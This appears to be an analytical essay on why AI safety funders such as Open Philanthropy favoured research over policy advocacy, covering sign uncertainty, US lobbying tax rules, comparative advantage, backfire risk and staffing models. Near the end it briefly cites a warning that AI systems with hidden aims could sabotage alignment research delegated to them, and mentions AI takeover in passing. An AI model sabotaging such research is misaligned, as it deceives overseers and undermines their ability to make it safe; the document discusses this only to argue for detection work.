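Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in the winter of 2020–21, argued that funders often didn't know whether achieving a policy goal would make outcomes better or worse. Muehlhauser called this sign uncertainty. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger from AI or shift development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might bring growth that makes politics more cooperative, or leave less time to make AI safe.

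He illustrated the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million:

- The first has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. It is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000.
- The second has the same 40 per cent chance of success, but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. It is worth 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000.

The second grant succeeds just as often but is worth half as much. A funder could turn it down without any dislike of politics.

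Research might come first because it can make later grants more valuable. In the example, if a study could identify the harmful projects in advance, the funder would skip them, and the second grant would be worth 40 units instead of 20. One study might also guide dozens of grants.

But research may fail to settle the question, and the chance to act may disappear in the meantime. Even a study that was certain to give the answer wouldn't be worth waiting for if the opportunity had less than a 50 per cent chance of lasting until the study was done. If the study had only a 50 per cent chance of giving the answer, waiting would be worth 30 units before counting the risk of losing the opportunity, which would need at least a two-in-three chance of lasting.

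Research of this kind has a mixed record. Muehlhauser has said that a fair amount of unpublished work on which goals to pursue usually failed to convince people who weren't already sympathetic to its conclusions, though it sometimes changed his own mind. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he wrote that he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research a year earlier, but that recent analyses had led him to expect the subsidies to be slightly harmful.

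Others also remember a shortage of good proposals. One person in the field knew someone who was gaining influence in government but left to do research because AI governance specialists had almost nothing for them to ask for. This is the opposite of what the critics describe, because the person gave up a promising political career for research that seemed more useful. The account is second-hand and covers only one case.

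### Whether funders still give this reason

Uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm never ruled out advocacy. Open Philanthropy said it would also fund advocacy for goals it had come to think were good, such as greater awareness of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system is safe. If this uncertainty was the real obstacle, its advocacy grants should have grown as it became surer about particular policies.

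By April 2023 Muehlhauser thought much had changed. He listed 12 policies that he tentatively expected to help, including licences for developing the most advanced models, compulsory reporting of some AI incidents, and off-switches for large computing clusters. He was speaking for himself, not his employer, and warned that any of the policies could be harmful and that none was ready to implement. He also sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares, so he had a tie to a company that such rules would apply to.

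In November 2024 he still cited uncertainty to explain why most of the money had gone to talent and basic knowledge. But a year later, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team blamed gaps in the field mainly on a lack of promising applications. The gaps included policy advice and advocacy in neglected countries, and developing and advocating for better model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI model should behave. Coefficient planned to design more projects itself and recruit founders to run them.

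Coefficient therefore seems confident that some kinds of advocacy would help, though it may still doubt others, such as calls for a pause. An employee also said the slow start was partly because Open Philanthropy, though keen on communications and advocacy, needed time to hire staff who understood the opportunities. That reflects limited capacity rather than a judgement that research is better. Doubt about whether advocacy would help or harm thus explains the grants of 2020 better than those of 2025.

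### Legal limits on lobbying

American tax law can make a funder's record look research-heavy whatever the funder thinks of advocacy. If a private foundation such as Good Ventures spends money on lobbying, or earmarks a grant for it, the Internal Revenue Service charges a tax of 20 per cent of the amount, and another 100 per cent if the foundation doesn't correct the mistake.

Lobbying here has a narrow meaning, mainly telling legislators or their staff what to think of specific legislation, or urging the public to contact them about it. Nonpartisan analysis is exempt, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, as long as it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion and doesn't directly urge them to act. A foundation can therefore pay for a study that favours a bill, but not for a campaign to get senators to vote for it.

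Public charities, which have 501(c)(3) status like private foundations but draw on broader support, may do some lobbying. Those that choose to follow a fixed spending formula can use 20 per cent of their first $500,000 of annual spending for lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1 million. They can spend only a quarter of this allowance on appeals to the public.

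| Charity's annual spending | Maximum spending on lobbying | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1.6 million | $230,000 | 14% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 6% |
| $34 million | $1 million | 3% |

A charity the size of the Center for AI Policy, with ten staff and $1.6 million a year, could afford between one and two full-time lobbyists, or about one for every six other employees. A large institute would have even fewer lobbyists relative to its other staff.

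A determined funder can use several gaps in the law, though. Foundations can give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as they don't earmark the money for lobbying. Asking an agency to change a regulation doesn't count as lobbying, and neither does most media work. Wealthy donors can also give personal money to 501(c)(4) groups, which face no such cap.

The tax rules can therefore explain why foundations' public records show little lobbying, but not a shortage of public education or community organising, or the preferences of donors who are free to give as they wish. A preference for research caused by tax law would also be an incentive effect, though one unrelated to prestige, and it would not show whether research is more useful.

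### Comparative advantage

Even if advocacy is more valuable in general, a particular researcher may do more good by staying in research. Suppose a researcher can produce either ten units of research or four units of advocacy in a year. If a unit of advocacy is worth twice as much as a unit of research, the four units of advocacy are worth only eight units of research. Switching makes sense only if a unit of advocacy is worth more than two and a half times as much as a unit of research.

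Green-Lowe partly agrees. He describes the best advocates as extroverts who enjoy keeping up with many strangers, and thinks those traits are uncommon among people who chose advanced intellectual work. But he thinks advocates are so scarce that researchers should retrain anyway, even if learning the job takes six months.

His other proposal, to hire people from politics, avoids the problem. He would find them through headhunters, who charge about 20 per cent of a recruit's salary, and he would guarantee recruits several years of funding, since many have families and mortgages. Comparative advantage can justify keeping today's researchers where they are, but not spending the next million dollars on more of them when a funder could hire lobbyists instead. An Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, also used comparative advantage to argue for recruiting people with long experience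 of Congress or animal welfare campaigns.

AI safety organisations may also prefer research because it is their comparative advantage. They know a lot about AI and, until recently, could present themselves as neutral experts. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, warned that policymakers now ask their aides who the safety advocates are, and that the answers often undermine any claim to neutrality. If he is right, staying out of politics protects these organisations less than it used to. He nevertheless argued against a popular movement in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*.

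### Fear of backfire

Sign uncertainty is about whether a policy would help if it passed. A campaign for a good policy can also do harm, for example by making one party hostile to the policy.

Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will* discusses a version of this worry from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Ngo argues that when advocates raise the alarm without concrete proposals, people can respond by racing to build AI or by founding new companies, as happened with OpenAI. Segerie partly agrees, but says advocates now have many specific requests, such as enforcing the European Union's code of practice.

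Protest carries a further risk, because organisations can't control everyone who shares their cause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. The protest groups Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but an incident like this could still make officials warier of people who had nothing to do with it.

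Green-Lowe thinks these dangers are easy to manage in ordinary lobbying. He says that courtesy prevents most of the damage, and that about four hours of training is enough to stop well-meaning people from using partisan comparisons. He also argues that waiting wouldn't avoid opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, so at least one of them would notice an AI safety bill whenever it appeared.

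This shows that industry opposition is hard to avoid, but a failed attempt may still do harm. Leicht argues that when even California rejects a modest safety bill, politicians elsewhere may conclude that the case for it was weak. California's later experience is mildly reassuring. The governor vetoed Scott Wiener's safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, the following year. One state's experience can't establish how often campaigns backfire, though, and the second bill may have passed because it required less.

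Quiet policy work can backfire too. One critic tentatively guessed that behind-the-scenes efforts had done more harm than good overall. The critic suspected that export controls on chips had fed an arms race with China, that companies' voluntary safety policies had delayed regulation, and that a presidential executive order had tied extinction risk to more partisan issues. A funder who pays for quiet policy work but refuses campaigns because they might backfire needs a reason to think the quiet work is safer.

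### Quiet policy work and the search for influence

Muehlhauser values quiet work for what he thinks it has achieved. Besides chip controls and the European code, he credits it with the network of government AI safety institutes and with companies' safety policies. He considers public argument a small, though perhaps necessary, part of the work needed, and notes that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people involved.

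Open Philanthropy began its 2020–21 post with a case from nuclear security. In 1991 two American foundations funded a task force whose report warned about the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. The president of the Carnegie foundation, one of the two funders, arranged for the authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. One author, Ash Carter, then helped draft a law that paid for former Soviet states to dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

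The case supports combining research with access to power, rather than research alone. The report might have achieved nothing if nobody had arranged the briefing, and most reports don't win the support of a senator like Nunn or Lugar. Muehlhauser chose the case to illustrate how large the effect of good policy can be, not how often such effects occur.

In a recent account, *The invisible side of AI governance*, Segerie estimates that the public never sees 70 per cent of CeSIA's work, such as memos for a single official. He contrasts advocates who arrive with a prepared message, which he calls the "bazooka", with those who first help officials with their problems and raise their own concerns once they are trusted. He thinks two or three people in the French executive matter more for AI policy than the whole parliament. CeSIA also helped with an international reporting framework for AI companies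 and got questions about whistleblower protection into it.

Quiet influence is hard to verify, and Segerie is describing his own organisation's strategy. A colleague told him that outside pressure may have helped insiders gain access. Access to a minister's office can also disappear after an election. Segerie measures success partly by how often official documents cite his recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objected that officials tend to cite ideas they already find acceptable, so a cautious adviser could look successful by that measure without changing much.

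If quiet work is as common as these accounts suggest, counts of advocates miss a lot of action. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, went further and argued that the AI safety community seeks power more than most comparable communities, including most other advocacy groups. He meant that its strategies tend to increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favouring job and grant applicants who worry about AI. He attributed this to the community's sense of urgency and its focus on results and elites.

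Ngo offered no measurements, and his comparison with other movements rests on his impression. A community can also gain power without using it to change policy, for example by raising a lot of money and spending most of it on research papers. But his argument weakens the view that the field is too bookish to act. It also challenges the preference for quiet work, because Ngo expected people to resist groups that seem to be gathering power, and thought that informing the public was less likely to provoke that resistance than seeking influence.

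### The staffing arithmetic

Green-Lowe's main reply is that researchers have too few people to support, like surveyors on a small building crew. He treats lawmaking as the goal and places advocates one step from it, people who draft bills two steps, people who comment on proposals three, and people who write general theory or forecasts four or more. He would assign perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field's staff to drafting bills, and doubts that a field with 60 advocates needs anyone to comment on proposals full-time.

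A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose each advocate produces one unit of progress, and each researcher raises every advocate's output by 1 per cent (an invented figure). With A advocates and R researchers,

progress = A × (1 + 0.01 × R).

Another advocate adds 1 + 0.01 × R to progress, while another researcher adds 0.01 × A. Adding a researcher therefore helps more only if advocates outnumber researchers by more than 100. With Green-Lowe's count of 55.75 advocates and 202.5 researchers, progress is about 169. Dividing the same people into 179 advocates and 79 researchers, the best split, would raise it to about 321.

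Under the model, the best split has more advocates than researchers even if research is much more useful. If each researcher raised advocates' output by 10 per cent, the best split would be about 134 advocates to 124 researchers. This result is stronger than Green-Lowe's example of builders and surveyors suggests, but it depends on assuming that research matters only when the field's own advocates use it.

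Officials, journalists and company engineers can also use research. If we assume for simplicity that each of them is as productive as an advocate, and that there are 202.5 researchers, another researcher would add more than another advocate once more than about 303 people in total were using the research. Congress and the federal agencies alone employ many times that number, though few of their employees may read a paper on AI governance.

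The right balance between researchers and advocates also depends on what the core task is. If it is making AI systems safe, technical researchers do the core work, and advocates support them by winning more time and better rules. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez reasoned in much the same way in 2022. The arithmetic would then favour researchers. Green-Lowe assumes that the core task is changing companies' incentives, which is plausible for AI governance but much less so for the whole field.

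Research's distance from a law is not always a good guide to its usefulness. Green-Lowe put a 73-page RAND paper on extinction risk at least four steps away from a law, but the experiment that Segerie finds most persuasive with policymakers proposes no law either.

### Whether enough is known to act

Green-Lowe also claims that the field knows enough to stop waiting. He wants developers of the most expensive models to get a second opinion before release, for example from an auditor, insurer or regulator. He estimates that his organisation's policies would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He weighs this against a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, which would be worth $1 trillion if each life is worth $1 million.

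The calculation leaves out the chance that the law does harm. If the same law had a 0.05 per cent chance of causing a disaster of that size, perhaps by moving development somewhere less careful, its expected benefit would be halved, and a 0.1 per cent chance would cancel it entirely. Large stakes magnify the harms as well as the benefits, so we can't tell from the stakes alone which is larger.

Green-Lowe answers several specific worries about regulation. He doubts that companies would move abroad, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called threats to leave "just negotiating leverage". He also doubts that audits would create a monopoly, because a company that can spend $1 billion training a model can afford a $1 million audit. He asks anyone who still thinks regulation might be harmful to name a specific harm that could outweigh the benefits. That is a fair request,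 and it shifts the debate from general uncertainty to claims that people can examine.

The two sides are closer on policy than the argument suggests. Muehlhauser's 2023 list also included independent audits and clearer liability for AI companies, and many attendees of the 2026 summit wanted more money for advocacy. The remaining dispute is mostly about how confident one must be before paying people to promote such policies.

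As a compromise, Segerie would keep funding research on questions that are still open, such as whether AI systems have morally important experiences, and on questions that could reverse the case for his strategy. One example is whether a human seizure of power using AI would be worse than an AI takeover. He objects to further study of dangers that people already understand well enough to act on. But people disagree about which questions belong in which group.

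### What AI can automate

Segerie expects the case for advocacy to grow stronger as AI improves. He argues that AI can speed up technical safety research and some policy analysis, but that agreement between people depends on trust and repeated conversation. If research gets faster while persuasion stays slow, the field should put more of its people into persuasion.

Much depends on which research becomes easy to automate. *Will we get automated alignment research* draws on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between three kinds of work. Work with a clear numerical target is the easiest to automate, ordinary experimental science is harder, and conceptual work, which people can check only by thinking about it, is the hardest. In AI safety, attacking a model to find its weaknesses is easier to automate than working out which threats matter.

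Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reached a similar conclusion in March. He thought AI was rapidly taking over the technical execution of research, but that within 18 months it wouldn't replace human judgement about which questions to ask. If so, senior researchers would become more valuable, and the people with the best reason to consider advocacy would be those who mainly carry out other people's experiments. If AI also learns to choose good questions, Segerie's argument will apply to many more researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, though his company profits from such expectations.

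Some research may also have to be done before AI systems take over the work. Carlsmith warns that systems with hidden aims could sabotage the alignment research people hand over to them. Somebody would first need to know how to detect that sabotage, which is a reason to keep good researchers on the problem now.

The persuasion half of the argument has less evidence behind it. Segerie says people ignore even forecasters with good records, and cites *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, as an example. But he also says the scenario reached some of the most important decision-makers. AI might also help with parts of advocacy, such as drafting briefings or finding the right official to approach, so each advocate could hold more meetings. Whatever AI can do in future, that wouldn't mean funders were wrong to favour research in 2015 or 2020, when AI could do very little of the work.

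### How to tell bias from sound judgement

Each reason for preferring research predicts something about how a funder would behave if the reason were genuine:

| Reason given | Behaviour that suggests sound judgement | Behaviour that suggests bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whether the policy would help | The funder pays for advocacy once it judges a policy good | The funder keeps commissioning papers on policies it already supports |
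| Tax law limits lobbying | Donors with no legal limits give much more to advocacy | Money with no legal limits leans just as far toward research |
| Researchers are unsuited to politics | The funder backs people with political experience | The funder turns those people down, or prefers researchers for political jobs |
| Campaigns backfire | Its forecasts of harm prove roughly right, and it judges quiet work by the same standard | The harm seldom happens, and only campaigns have to prove they are safe |
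| Few good advocacy projects apply | The funder searches as hard for advocates as for researchers and finds few | The funder searches mainly for researchers |

An analyst could start with Muehlhauser's 12 policies and, for each one, list the grants that Open Philanthropy and its successor made after April 2023, separating research from quiet policy work and public advocacy. The analyst would need the funder's help, because the public database is incomplete. The analyst would also need to check whether anyone had submitted a good proposal to promote each policy, since a funder can't support a campaign that nobody wants to run.

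The forecasts of backfire would take longer to check. Before deciding on an advocacy grant, a funder could write down how likely it thought the project was to succeed or do harm, then follow both the projects it funded and those it refused. Some refused projects would find money elsewhere, and their results would show whether the funder had been too cautious. A funder that wants more research first could also state which finding would persuade it to fund a campaign, so others could check whether it did so once the finding arrived.
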